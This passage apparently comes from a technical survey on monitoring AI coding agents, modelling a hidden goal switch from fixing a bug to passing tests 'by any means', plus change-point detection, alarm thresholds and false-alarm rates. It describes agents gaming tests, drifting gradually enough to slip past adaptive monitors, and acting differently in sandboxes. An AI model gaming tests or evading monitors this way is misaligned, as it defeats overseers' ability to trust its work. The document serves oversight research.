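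Evidence about hidden states is scarcer and more favourable to the assumption. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) decoded sequences of hidden states from reasoning models and checked whether two steps of the fitted chain matched the actual changes over two steps. In the worked example, this would mean that an agent with goal B has it again two steps later with probability 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.812. The decoded sequences passed this check better than shuffled ones, but that is an easy standard to meet. First-order chains also did better than second-order chains in a direct comparison in the large majority of runs. However, the method assumes a first-order chain from the start, which may have biased the decoded states towards one. The states were also not known goals, so testing the assumption for goals would require logs in which the agent's goal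 is known at every step.

### Adding counters and notes

The simplest remedy is to add facts from the log to the visible situation. If the probability of each action depends on the previous action as well as the goal, the worked example needs 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 free probabilities instead of 6. The second test edit then leaves the belief at 0.278, as it should if the agent was only continuing the first edit. The operator can also make the transition model depend on the log, for instance by making a switch to goal B more likely after each failed test run. The filter can read the number of failed runs from the log, so the number of hidden states stays at two.

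The agent's notes are harder to include. A person or another language model would have to reduce them to a few values, such as whether they describe the tests as wrong. Notes may also leave out much of what influences the agent. In Vaid's experiment, most of the effect of an accepted cheat disappeared when the next agent received only the notes.

A model that records the exact history instead of a summary quickly needs too many states to be practical. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, give the example of a maze with 127 locations. A model that remembers the last two locations has 127² = 16,129 states, and one that remembers three has over two million. Increasing the order of a Markov chain causes the same problem. The SWE-agent runs contain 24 kinds of step, so a first-order chain needs 24 × 23 = 552 free probabilities, a second-order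 chain needs 13,248, and a seventh-order chain needs more than 10¹¹. Most combinations would never occur in the data. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), which uses Markov chains to recognise machine-written text, found that accuracy fell as the order increased and attributes this to sparse counts. The seven-step regression that Cho and colleagues used avoids the problem by giving each earlier step its own weight instead of estimating a probability for every combination.

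### Explicit durations

In the standard model, the chance of leaving a state is the same at every step. An explicit-duration model, also called a hidden semi-Markov model, instead specifies the probability p(d) that a state lasts exactly d steps. If the state has already lasted d steps, the chance that it now ends is

h(d) = p(d) / [p(d) + p(d+1) + p(d+2) + …].

Suppose a testing phase lasts three, four or five actions with equal probability. Then h, the probability that the phase ends at this point, is 0 after one or two actions, 1/3 after three, 1/2 after four and 1 after five. The hidden state now consists of the phase and the number of actions it has lasted, and this pair is Markov again.

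The filter would track 100 combinations of the coding agent's two goals and durations of up to 50 actions. Updating them takes little computation, because at each step the count either rises by one or starts again. Estimating p(d) is harder, because a log of 200 actions contains only about four complete spells if goals last 50 actions on average.

The chain of copies that Murphy suggests is a simpler way to get realistic durations, but it always makes a state more likely to end the longer it has lasted. That may suit phases of work, such as the reading and writing phases that Li and Wang found in their agents' logs. Goals may instead become less likely to end the longer they last, since Arike and colleagues' agents returned to their main goal less reliably after a longer time away from it. With explicit durations, the operator can make h(d) fall, say from 0.10 at the first step to 0.02 after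 50.

### A recurrent network in place of the transition table

Sheng and colleagues' model, PRISM, learns what to remember. At each step a small recurrent network reads the latest observation, updates a vector that summarises the run so far, and outputs a weight fₜ(k) for each possible intention k. PRISM then combines this weight with the probability of the action under that intention:

P(intention k at step t) ∝ fₜ(k) · P(aₜ | sₜ, k).

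The formula resembles the filter's update, but it uses the network's output in place of the prediction from the transition table. The action probabilities assume that the agent makes noisily rational choices under a separate reward function for each intention, and PRISM estimates these reward functions from the data.

The researchers first tested PRISM on a simulated agent whose switching rule they knew. The agent walks across a grid towards a goal and keeps a count c of the barriers it has met. It gives up and turns back with probability 0.15c, capped at 0.9, and the count resets to zero when it switches. With 1,024 runs for training and testing, PRISM predicted held-out behaviour best and followed the rising count in the paper's example. A model with first-order switching predicted almost as well, even though the true rule violated its assumption. The first-order model was weakest at recovering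 what the agent wanted after giving up. An operator might therefore lose little by using it to forecast actions, but could lose more if they need to know the agent's goal.

On recordings of ten thirsty mice exploring the 127-location maze in darkness, PRISM found three intentions, which the researchers interpret as seeking water, going home and exploring. Its log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, better than the −0.73 of a model that used a fixed two-step history. On recordings of people steering robot arms, PRISM separated approaching, grasping, carrying and idling, which are more like phases of a task than goals.

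PRISM would need changes before it could monitor a coding agent. It estimates intentions from complete recordings, and it needs to know how each action changes the situation. In the maze, the network's input also includes the current action, which the formula uses again in P(aₜ | sₜ, k). This may count the same evidence twice, so the resulting weights may not be reliable probabilities. An operator could train the network on finished logs and give it only earlier actions when it runs live. But its memory would be a vector of 128 unlabelled numbers, which an engineer would find much harder to check than a count of failed test runs.

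## The stationarity assumption and models that are retrained

Suppose the coding agent's developer updates it, and the new version has learned to correct faulty tests as part of an honest repair. Many of the projects it works on have faulty tests, so an agent with goal A (fix the bug) now edits tests four times as often as before, but the operator's filter still uses the old probabilities. The fifth condition, that the transition and action models stay the same, excludes this case.

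### Changes of state and changes of rules

*Discovering the Hidden Structure of Complex Dynamic Systems* (2013) defines stationarity as the requirement that P(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) be the same for all t. The state itself can still change at any step. For example, the transition table gives a probability of 0.02 to a switch from goal A to goal B (get the tests to pass by any means), and the filter can infer the switch from the actions that follow. Goal drift within a run also fits the assumption, as a change of state, if its probability per step stays constant.

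A change of rules alters the network's probability tables. If the probability of a test edit under goal A rises from 0.05 to 0.20, neither value of the goal variable describes the change. The filter still divides all the probability between A and B, so the extra test edits raise the probability of goal B.

Several kinds of event can change the rules for a deployed agent:

| Event | Example for the coding agent | What becomes outdated |
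|---|---|---|
| Further training | It learns to correct faulty tests | Action probabilities under goal A |
| New model version | It gives up on a difficult bug sooner | Transition probabilities |
| New prompt | The instructions forbid test edits without permission | Action probabilities under both goals |
| New toolset | One command now edits a file and runs the tests | The action labels themselves |
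| New users | Their projects contain more faulty tests | Action probabilities under goal A, and perhaps the starting belief |

Some of these changes no longer violate the stationarity assumption if the network includes their cause. If the action model already has a column for projects with faulty tests, new users only change how often the filter uses that column. A prompt can also be included as part of the visible situation, but the operator needs logs recorded under that prompt to estimate the action probabilities.

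Companies update their models often and do not always announce it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documentation of nine companies that offer their models through an API, the interface other software uses to call a model. The model name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Five of the nine companies document a way to request a fixed version, but even then the company could change a safety filter or how it routes requests. The researchers found no company that lets outsiders verify that the system they are being served is the one they evaluated.

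*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of unintended changes. Altered system prompts caused three incidents with xAI's Grok in 2025. That year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic also degraded some of Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected the bugs. At the peak, they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

New versions of a model can behave quite differently on the same task. In Li and Wang's logs, GPT-5.6 Sol drafted for far longer at a time than GPT-6 Sol, so a transition table fitted to one would describe the other badly.

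### The same log after an update

Let the update change the action probabilities under goal A as follows, and leave everything else in the worked example as it was.

| Action | Goal A before | Goal A after | Goal B | Ratio, B to A, before | Ratio, B to A, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Edit the source | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Run the tests | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
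| Edit the tests | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 6 | 1.5 |

The operator records the same four actions and starts with the same belief of 0.05 in goal B. After the file read, the belief is 0.05 × 0.20 / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.35) = 0.029. The remaining steps work as before:

| Action | Belief in B, outdated filter | Belief in B, updated filter |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| Run the tests | 0.051 | 0.067 |
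| Edit the tests | 0.293 | 0.114 |
| Edit the tests | 0.698 | 0.170 |

An operator with the outdated filter would think the agent was probably gaming the tests. With the right numbers, goal A is nearly five times as likely as goal B given the same log.

As with the honest agent on a project full of faulty tests, a longer log makes the error worse, because the outdated filter counts each honest test edit as strong evidence for goal B.

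Refitting the filter makes it accurate and corrects the false accusations, but it can't restore the evidence lost when the agent's update made the two goals look more alike. An action under goal B now provides 0.087 nats of evidence on average instead of 0.37. Raising the odds on B from 1 in 1,000 to even therefore takes about 80 actions instead of 19, but goal B lasts only ten actions on average.

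### Hidden states found in training

An operator might also be able to track training, the slower process that changes the agent's rules. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) fitted an HMM to training itself in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. They trained small networks repeatedly with different random seeds and saved checkpoints, or copies of the weights, throughout each run. They reduced each checkpoint to 14 statistics, such as the average size and the variance of the weights, and fitted the HMM to the resulting sequences.

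One task was adding two numbers modulo 113. Networks trained on it typically memorise the training examples first, then much later and rather suddenly learn to solve new ones, a pattern called grokking. The 40 runs took several routes through the hidden states. The share of time a run spent in each state explained 98 percent of the variation in how long the network took to learn the task. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and time spent in it correlates with slower learning. Adding normalisation layers and making other small changes to the training removed the detours, and the network learned about 30 times faster.

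These hidden states are phases of optimisation. Every network had the same task in every state, and the HMM's observations were statistics of the weights and included no actions. A network being trained toward any goal could be in a state labelled "large, widely spread weights".

Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, trained separate classifiers on successive periods of data and applied an HMM to their weights. One set of classifiers sorted Reddit posts from 35 periods into true content and kinds of misinformation, and the other sorted Yelp reviews from 56 periods by star rating. The HMM divided the Reddit timeline into 11 states and the Yelp timeline into 15. Classifiers did better on data from other periods in the same state than on data from periods in different states, even after Guan controlled for the time between periods.

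The states mostly reflect changes in the data. On Reddit, the difference in label mix between two states predicted poor transfer better than the distance between their weights did (correlations of −0.88 and −0.62). Cutting the timeline into equal-length blocks also reproduced most of the advantage (0.104 out of 0.109, on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1). Each classifier had the same task throughout and started from fresh weights, so no single network moved from one state to another. Guan notes that a deployed model, by contrast, usually accumulates data over time.

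Both studies support treating training as a sequence of distinct regimes, at least for some tasks. Grokking shows that a network's performance can change abruptly after a long period with little visible progress. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) used change-point methods like those described below to search a language model's checkpoints for the moment when the model began to distinguish good sentences from bad ones. However, these are changes in ability, and a sudden new ability, such as recognising a faulty test, can change an agent's action probabilities from one checkpoint to the next while its goals stay the same.

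### A model with two clocks

The update can itself be part of a DBN if the model has two clocks. The fast clock advances with each action and the slow one with each checkpoint or release. Let θₖ stand for all the numbers in the transition and action tables of version k. The probability of the tables and logs of K versions is then

P(θ₁) · ∏ P(θₖ | θₖ₋₁) · ∏ P(logs of version k | θₖ),

where the first product runs over k = 2, …, K and the second over k = 1, …, K. Within one version, the goal changes from action to action and the tables stay fixed. Between versions the tables change too, and P(θₖ | θₖ₋₁) describes how far they tend to move.

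This model is stationary again, because it treats the changing tables as a hidden state that evolves under a constant rule. The operator now has to assume only that the change from version 5 to version 6 is about as large as earlier changes, not that the two versions behave alike.

The slow transition model determines how much old data is worth. Suppose the operator has 2,000 labelled actions of the old version under goal A, of which 100 were test edits. In the first 100 labelled actions of the new version, 20 are test edits. The estimated probability of a test edit depends on how many actions' worth of weight the old data keep:

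| Weight of the old data | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 actions | (100 + 20) / (2,000 + 100) | 0.057 |
| 40 actions | (2 + 20) / (40 + 100) | 0.157 |
| None | 20 / 100 | 0.200 |

If the true probability is now 0.20, discarding the old data gives the best estimate. But if the update had not changed the agent's habits, an estimate from 100 new actions could easily be off by a factor of two, and the old data would have been valuable. An intermediate weight makes sense when the operator doesn't know whether the habits changed. The right weight depends on how much the probability tables changed in past updates, and ten releases allow only nine comparisons between consecutive versions.

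If the log records the model version, the operator can see when it changes and only has to estimate θₖ. After an unannounced update, the operator also has to infer that the version has changed. An earlier version can also return, such as when a provider withdraws a bad release or routes requests between two models. *Inference of Temporally Varying Bayesian Networks* (2012) uses a hidden regime to select the network that applies at each moment, so it can pool data from separate periods of the same regime. A method that only detects changes would usually relearn the returning version without using its earlier data.

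### Networks that change between epochs

Robinson and Hartemink (2010), in *Learning Non-Stationary Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, let the arrows of a DBN change over time. One of their motivating examples is a young songbird learning songs from the birds around it. The flow of information between regions of its brain gradually changes as it learns, and earlier researchers had to fit separate networks to separate parts of the brain recordings.

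Their model divides the data into epochs, each with its own network. It describes the later networks by the arrows they gain or lose relative to the one before. The score of a complete history is, up to a constant,

log P(data | networks, change times) − λₛ·s − λₘ·m,

where s is the total number of arrows added or removed and m is the number of epochs. A large λₘ means that the modeller expects few changes, and a large λₛ means that each change is probably small. A sampling algorithm explores possible histories by adding or deleting an arrow, shifting a change time, or splitting and merging changes. It can work with known change times, with a known number of epochs at unknown times, or with neither.

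An update could well add an arrow to the coding agent's network. If a new version starts rereading its notes on failed repairs, its next goal may depend on how many repairs have failed. However, Robinson and Hartemink's model has no hidden variables, so it can't include an unobserved goal. It also analyses a finished recording, whereas a monitor has to work during the run. Finally, it detects changes in the arrows, but the update in the worked example changes only the numbers.

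Grzegorczyk and Husmeier (2009) come closer to that case in *Non-stationary continuous dynamic Bayesian networks*. They keep one graph for the whole series, which lets the segments share some information, but allow the parameters to differ between segments. They also infer the number and position of the change points. Their method is for continuous data, so it would suit the drift score better than the four types of action. *Bayesian Network Models for Incomplete and Dynamic Data* (2019) describes a third variant, in which both the arrows and the parameters vary smoothly. That might fit an agent that learns a little from every task, but a new release is more like an abrupt change.

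### How long since the last change

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives a method that works as data arrive. Its hidden variable is the run length, the number of observations since the last change. At each step the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The hazard H is the probability of a drop, and it is constant if changes are equally likely at any time. The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates it with each observation, much as the goal filter updates the probability of each goal. For each run length, it also predicts the next observation using only the data since the supposed change.

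For example, an operator might track only whether each action is a test edit. The agent made 10 test edits in the 200 actions before a certain night and 8 in the 40 actions since. Each run begins with the formula of the learning catch-all described earlier, which gives a test edit a probability of 1/4 before any data. The last 40 actions are about 19 times as probable if a new run began that night as if the old one continued.

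With a constant hazard of 1/500, the odds of a change on exactly that night, against no change at all, are still only about 1 to 26. Suppose the operator knows that the provider released something that night and sets H to 0.5 for that step. The odds are then 19 to 1 in favour of a change in behaviour, so a release calendar can replace a good deal of data.

Adams and MacKay assume that the parameters before and after a change are independent, so their method starts learning from scratch after each detected change. This wastes data if the update altered only one habit out of twenty. The slow clock's discounted counts avoid this problem. The basic version of Adams and MacKay's method also assumes that observations within a run are independent, but the coding agent's test edits come in clusters. An operator could replace the simple prediction for each run length with a goal filter fitted to the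 data since the supposed change, but would then have to run many filters side by side.

### CUSUM

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, is simpler and keeps only one number. E. S. Page introduced it in the 1950s. The operator needs the probability f₀ of each observation before the change and its probability f₁ after the change. Each observation x receives the score ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)], and the running total is

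Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + score of observation n), starting from W₀ = 0.

The scores are negative on average before the change and positive after it. Resetting the total to zero whenever it turns negative keeps it from falling far below zero during a long period without change, which would delay the alarm.

To look for the update in the worked example, let f₀ and f₁ be the old and new action probabilities under goal A. A file read scores ln(0.35/0.40) = −0.13, a source edit −0.18, a test run −0.22 and a test edit ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39. For the familiar log, the total develops as follows:

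| Action | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | −0.13 | 0 |
| Run the tests | −0.22 | 0 |
| Edit the tests | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Edit the tests | 1.39 | 2.77 |

The procedure raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold b. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the average time to a false alarm grows in proportion to eᵇ, while the average delay after a real change is about b divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀. That divergence is 0.14 nats here, so a threshold of 6.9 gives roughly one false alarm per 1,000 actions and a delay of about 49 actions. Raising the threshold to 9.2 makes false alarms ten times rarer and lengthens the delay to only 66 actions.

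*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports that when false alarms are rare, no procedure with the same false-alarm rate has a substantially shorter delay, provided observations are independent and both distributions are known. The operator can also pool the actions of many agents, since a release affects them all. Fifty agents would produce the required 49 actions almost at once.

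In practice the operator rarely knows f₁ in advance. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested CUSUM on a related problem, detecting when a language model starts to make things up. A version that assumed Gaussian data took 41 tokens to detect the onset, far more than the theoretical minimum, because a Gaussian fit the 33 measurements it used poorly.

The baseline f₀ can also be a problem. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested calibrated detectors on changes in models' behaviour over long dialogues. In one of its studies, no configuration detected more than 6.7 percent of the changes. In the other, the answers had begun to deteriorate at the first turn, even in the dialogues meant to represent normal behaviour, so there was no clean period to compare with. An operator who starts monitoring an agent after an unnoticed update also lacks a clean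 period for comparison.

### A new goal or a new way of pursuing the old one

The CUSUM in the example was built to detect a model update, and it rises by 0.14 per action after the harmless one. It rises about twice as fast, by 0.29 per action, while an agent under the old rules has goal B. An alarm means that the old table for goal A no longer fits, which could be due to either an update or a change of goal.

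An experiment with learning agents shows the same ambiguity. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained a speaker and a listener to cooperate. The speaker saw the colour of the target landmark and sent a message, and the listener moved towards the landmark it took the message to mean. Halfway through training, the researchers gave the landmarks new colours in some runs, so the agents needed a new code for the same goal. In the other runs, they moved the reward to the landmark farthest from the original target, which changed the goal.

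Their detector monitored the agents' rewards. Its first alarm came 262 episodes after the change of colours and 251 after the change of reward, on average over three runs each. The delays after the change of reward varied too much between runs for the experiment to show that timing can distinguish the two changes. The detector also raised about ten alarms per run before anything had changed, or one every 2,000 episodes. A monitor with only an action log has less information, since it doesn't see the reward.

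The details of the log can sometimes separate the explanations. Suppose test edits rise to 20 percent of actions across all of an operator's agents. Under the old rules, this would happen if the agents had goal B 60 percent of the time. They would then read files in 28 percent of their actions and run tests in 28 percent, compared with 35 and 20 percent after the harmless update. This difference provides 0.021 nats of evidence per action, so if the two explanations were equally likely at first, about 330 actions would give the update odds of 1,000 to 1. The timing of the test edits would also help, because periods of goal B produce clusters of them.

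This comparison works only because the operator knows how agents with goal B behave and assumes that the update didn't affect that behavior. Without that assumption, a new goal C could have exactly the same action probabilities as the updated goal A. One new version might correct wrong tests, and another might weaken inconvenient ones, each in 20 percent of its actions. Both explanations would then give any log the same probability, so the operator's initial odds between them would never change. The objection is correct, and no change-point method that uses the same four action labels can overcome it.

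The operator can solve this problem only with a different kind of evidence. Reading the test edits, or labelling corrections and deletions differently, would distinguish the two versions in this example. Hidden tests would too, because they can catch faulty code that weakened tests let through. The operator can also have the old and new versions fix the same bugs in a sandbox. If the new version edits more tests there and its repairs still pass the hidden tests, a new way of pursuing goal A is the better explanation, unless the agent recognises the sandbox and behaves differently in it.

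A simpler check can show whether the served model has changed at all. Chauvin and colleagues send a model fixed inputs for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest randomness setting, even a tiny change in the model switches which token it picks, so the answer visibly changes. They found such inputs for most of the 131 services they tested, and the method cost about one thirtieth as much as earlier ones that also use only the model's output. Because the inputs are fixed, new users and mid-task goal switches can't cause a false alarm. But the method also detects changes that have no practical effect on the agent's work, and it doesn't show how the action table has changed.

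### Refitting after each update

To keep a goal filter accurate, an operator first has to know which model version produced each log. Requesting a fixed version prevents some unexpected changes and gives the operator time to test the next version before switching. It only postpones the switch, because providers eventually retire old versions. Abraham and Bucknall also found that a model with the same name can behave differently on different hosting services, for instance because one filters content by default. The logs used for fitting should therefore come from the service on which the agent will run.

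The operator then needs new logs with known goals. As calculated earlier, about 2,000 actions per goal are enough to estimate the ratio for test edits fairly well. Estimating the ratio separately for ten kinds of situation would raise the total for two goals to 40,000 actions. The operator can reduce this number by reusing data from the old version and giving it less weight, and can automate much of the collection with a fixed set of sandbox tasks. With a release every two months, the operator would have to repeat the collection about six times a year.

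The transition table is harder to refit. An agent with goal A switches to goal B in 2 percent of steps, so 2,000 actions contain about 40 switches, and the estimated rate would usually fall between 1.4 and 2.6 percent. That would be precise enough, but calculating it requires knowing when each switch happened. Sandbox runs with instructed goals don't provide this information, because the instruction fixes the goal. Most operators would probably have to keep the old switching probabilities and check how much the results depend on them.

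Continuously re-estimating the tables from recent logs, without labels, could cause the monitor to miss a gradual change in the agent's behavior. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested a similar monitor on a simulated group of agents that exchanged answers to questions, some of whose answers changed over time. A monitor with fixed limits raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned the new answers. A monitor that set its limits from the latest 200 steps avoided these alarms. It also detected an agent that shifted, over 10 steps, to giving a planted phrase instead of an answer up to 75 percent of the time. When the same shift took 800 steps, the limits moved along with it and the monitor largely missed the change.

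Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. A goal filter that refits itself from unlabelled logs would have the same weakness. If successive versions of the coding agent edited tests a little more often for bad reasons, each refit would add the increase to the table for goal A, and the estimated probability of goal B would stay low. The labels therefore have to come from something that doesn't adapt to the agent, such as hidden tests that the operator wrote before the first release.

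## From a belief to an alarm

After the four logged actions in the worked example, the filter gives a probability of 0.698 that the coding agent has goal B (get the tests to pass by any means). The operator still has to decide whether to let the agent carry on, have someone read the log, or stop the run. The best choice depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do and on whether the filter's probabilities are accurate.

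### Costs and thresholds

Suppose that stopping an honest agent wastes $5 of computing and staff time, while letting an agent with goal B finish costs $45 in faulty code. If p is the probability of goal B, stopping costs $5(1 − p) on average and continuing costs $45p. Stopping is cheaper when p is above 5/(5 + 45) = 0.10. In general, the threshold is F/(F + M), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed alarm.

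If a reviewer can read the log for $3 and always recognises the goal, the operator should let the agent continue when the probability is below 3/45 = 0.067, ask for a review when it is between 0.067 and 0.40, and stop the run when it is above 0.40. In the worked example, the first test edit (0.293) would trigger a review, and the second (0.698) would justify stopping the run. Without a reviewer, the first edit would be enough to justify stopping it.

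This rule does not account for the value of waiting for more evidence. Waiting for one more action is reasonable if the agent is editing files on a separate branch, but not if its next command could delete a database.

### Rare failures and false alarms

If 1 run in 1,000 goes wrong, and an alarm catches 90 percent of these runs but also goes off in 1 percent of the others, only about 8 percent of alarms are true. In 100,000 runs, 100 go wrong and the alarm catches 90 of them, but it also goes off in 999 good runs, so 90 of 1,089 alarms are true. Catching every bad run would raise the share of true alarms to just 9 percent. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent instead would raise it to 47 percent.

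A filter accounts for the base rate through its starting belief and transition model, but only if the operator sets them correctly. The worked example assumes goal B is common, with a long-run share of one in six. Suppose instead that 1 run in 1,000 turns to goal B, at a random point in its 200 actions. The starting belief and the probability of switching from A to B are then both 0.000005. The same four actions now leave the belief in B at about 0.0004, and the agent would have to edit tests seven times in a row to raise it above one half.

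Tests of monitors often contain so many failures that they hide how many alarms would be false if failures were rare. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that failed without any error message. Their combined detector caught 63 percent of failures and flagged 10 percent of successful runs. About 98 percent of its alarms were true, but 87 percent of the runs in that test had failed. They calculate that 25 percent of alarms would be true if 5 percent of runs failed, and 6 percent if 1 percent did.

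According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered the highest-level alert. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but this doesn't show how many cases both the employees and the monitor missed.

Anthropic uses classifiers to approve or block the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. They are meant to catch overeager actions, such as deleting remote branches after misreading an instruction. According to the website gu-log (2026), the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 real tool calls. The full system reduced this to 0.4 percent, but it missed 17 percent of the 52 real overeager actions in the evaluation, compared with 6.6 percent for the first stage. Even with only 0.4 percent of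 calls wrongly flagged, 55 percent of runs with 200 calls would contain at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. That may be acceptable if an alarm only blocks one call, but it would be far too many false alarms if each one stopped the whole run.

### Calibration and repeated checks

A filter is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the agent has each goal. For example, the agent should have goal B in 30 percent of the steps where the filter's belief in goal B is 0.30. The Brier score measures accuracy by averaging the squared difference between the filter's belief in goal B and the truth, which is 1 if the agent has goal B and 0 if it has goal A. After the agent's update in the earlier example, the outdated filter's belief in goal B was 0.698 and the refitted filter's was 0.170. If the agent had goal A, their squared errors would be 0.49 and 0.03.

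If goal B accounts for one step in six, a monitor that always reports a probability of one in six is calibrated but useless. Its Brier score is 0.139, and the filter should at least score lower than that. When goal B is very rare, a monitor that always reports its average frequency gets a nearly perfect score, so researchers should report the filter's improvement over that monitor as well as its score.

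Ambiguous logs are especially hard to handle. In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) inferred moving agents' destinations from partial paths. Their method stayed calibrated while a path still fitted several goals, but the filters and classifiers they compared it with settled on one goal too early or became overconfident.

Even a calibrated belief can cause many false alarms if the operator checks it after every action. In the worked example, two test edits in a row always push the belief in B above 0.5. An agent that keeps goal A for 200 actions makes two test edits in a row at least once in 38 percent of runs, so a threshold of 0.5 stops at least that share of them.

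Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, address this problem with a sequential test. It starts with a score for each step from any existing program that judges an agent's progress. After step t, the method computes

Mₜ = P(scores so far | the run fails) / P(scores so far | the run succeeds).

This is the same kind of ratio that the goal filter accumulates. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate it from labelled runs, using a simple classifier for each step. They then record the highest value M reaches in each of a separate set of successful runs, and choose a threshold that only a permitted share of these maxima exceed. The false-alarm rate therefore applies to the whole run, however many times the operator checks.

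They tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and questions with three agents. On HotpotQA, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40 percent, the results were as follows:

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original score, fixed threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Original score, threshold set from run maxima | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The comparison shows that both the ratio and the threshold matter, but a 40 percent false-alarm rate is far too high for rare failures. Lower rates require more data. With this procedure, guaranteeing a rate of at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes at least 299 successful runs, and guaranteeing 0.1 percent takes 2,995. The guarantee also assumes that future runs resemble the calibration runs, so an operator would need new calibration runs after an update to the agent.

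E-valuator predicts whether an agent's final answer will be wrong, but an agent with the right goal can also give a wrong answer. To detect a change of goal instead, an operator could use the goal filter's belief as the input score and replace the failed runs with runs in which the agent switched to goal B.

### Detection delay

Detection delay is the number of actions between a change of goal and the alarm. As with a lower CUSUM threshold, a more sensitive alarm shortens the delay but goes off more often without cause. The following simple rules illustrate this with the test-edit probabilities from the worked example, 0.30 under goal B and 0.05 under goal A:

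| Alarm after | Average wait under goal B | Average wait under goal A |
|---|---|---|
| One test edit | 3.3 actions | 20 actions |
| Two in a row | 14 actions | 420 actions |
| Three in a row | 51 actions | 8,420 actions |

Goal B lasts ten actions on average, so waiting for two edits in a row will often miss it entirely. The filter does somewhat better than these rules because it also uses the other actions, but it involves the same trade-off. The usual formal aim is to minimise the worst average delay while keeping the average time to a false alarm above a chosen limit. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) states this aim and applies it to detecting when a model becomes confident in its answer.

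A reported delay is therefore hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) simulated a filter that took just over one step on average to detect a failing tool, even when one of the filter's probabilities was wrong. But the warning signal was 45 times as likely from a failing tool as from a healthy one, while a test edit is only six times as likely under goal B. The paper gives no false-alarm rates, which it says an operator would need before deployment.

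*What Changed?* (2026) instead tried to adjust several change detectors so that they raised no false alarms on unchanging data. Two of them raised false alarms at every setting. A test designed for continuous checking raised none, but its detection delay was about 20 percent longer.

The share of changes detected can also be misleading. In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026), a robot that could detect changes in behaviour had 1.11 collisions per episode after a change, compared with 2.34 without detection. But with one method that detected 97.3 percent of changes, the robot still spent 13.4 steps at a dangerously close distance afterwards, against 5.3 with perfect detection.

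### Counting in seconds or in actions

Some monitors keep a running score that fades with clock time. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, tested one on 20 recorded runs of a coding agent, each 25 to 59 actions long. The score was a modelled level of "frustration" that rose after events such as errors, faded with a half-life of 150 seconds, and triggered an alarm whenever it was at or above 0.7. The recordings had no timestamps, so Modgil replayed them with different fixed gaps between actions.

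The agent's actions were identical at every gap length. With gaps of one second or less, every run crossed the threshold and then stayed above it almost all the time. With gaps of 60 seconds, only one run crossed it, and with gaps of 150 seconds or more, none did.

A simpler monitor adds 0.15 to its score for each failed action and lets the score decay over time. If no time passes between actions, five failures raise the score to 0.75. If actions are 60 seconds apart, the score keeps 75.8 percent of its value from one action to the next, so no number of failures can raise it above 0.15/(1 − 0.758) = 0.62.

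A CUSUM that counted errors per action raised the same alarms at every gap, but Modgil reports 26 alarms at every setting, which is too many for a good detector. An alarm that goes off only when the frustration score rises past the threshold, and resets after a clear fall, sounded at most three times per run.

The study is small, and Modgil has corrected three errors in it. The first version misdescribed how five additional runs were timed, reported a correlation that added no information, and made too broad a claim about real coding agents. The median gap in those five runs was 1.5 seconds, but they used a small model, and a companion paper found longer gaps in a production system. The arithmetic behind the two extremes still holds. The goal filter avoids the problem by using one slice per action, so its transition model advances only when the agent acts.

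### Predicting unsafe states

An operator can also predict harmful outcomes directly. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reduces everything it observes to a few yes-or-no facts chosen by an expert. For a household agent, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of these facts is a state, and some states are unsafe.

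The monitor learns a Markov chain by counting transitions between these states in recorded runs. The probability u(s) of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s then satisfies

u(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · u(s′),

with u = 1 in unsafe states and u = 0 in states from which the agent can't reach one. When the probability of staying safe, 1 − u(s), falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

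Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 recorded runs per task to learn the chain:

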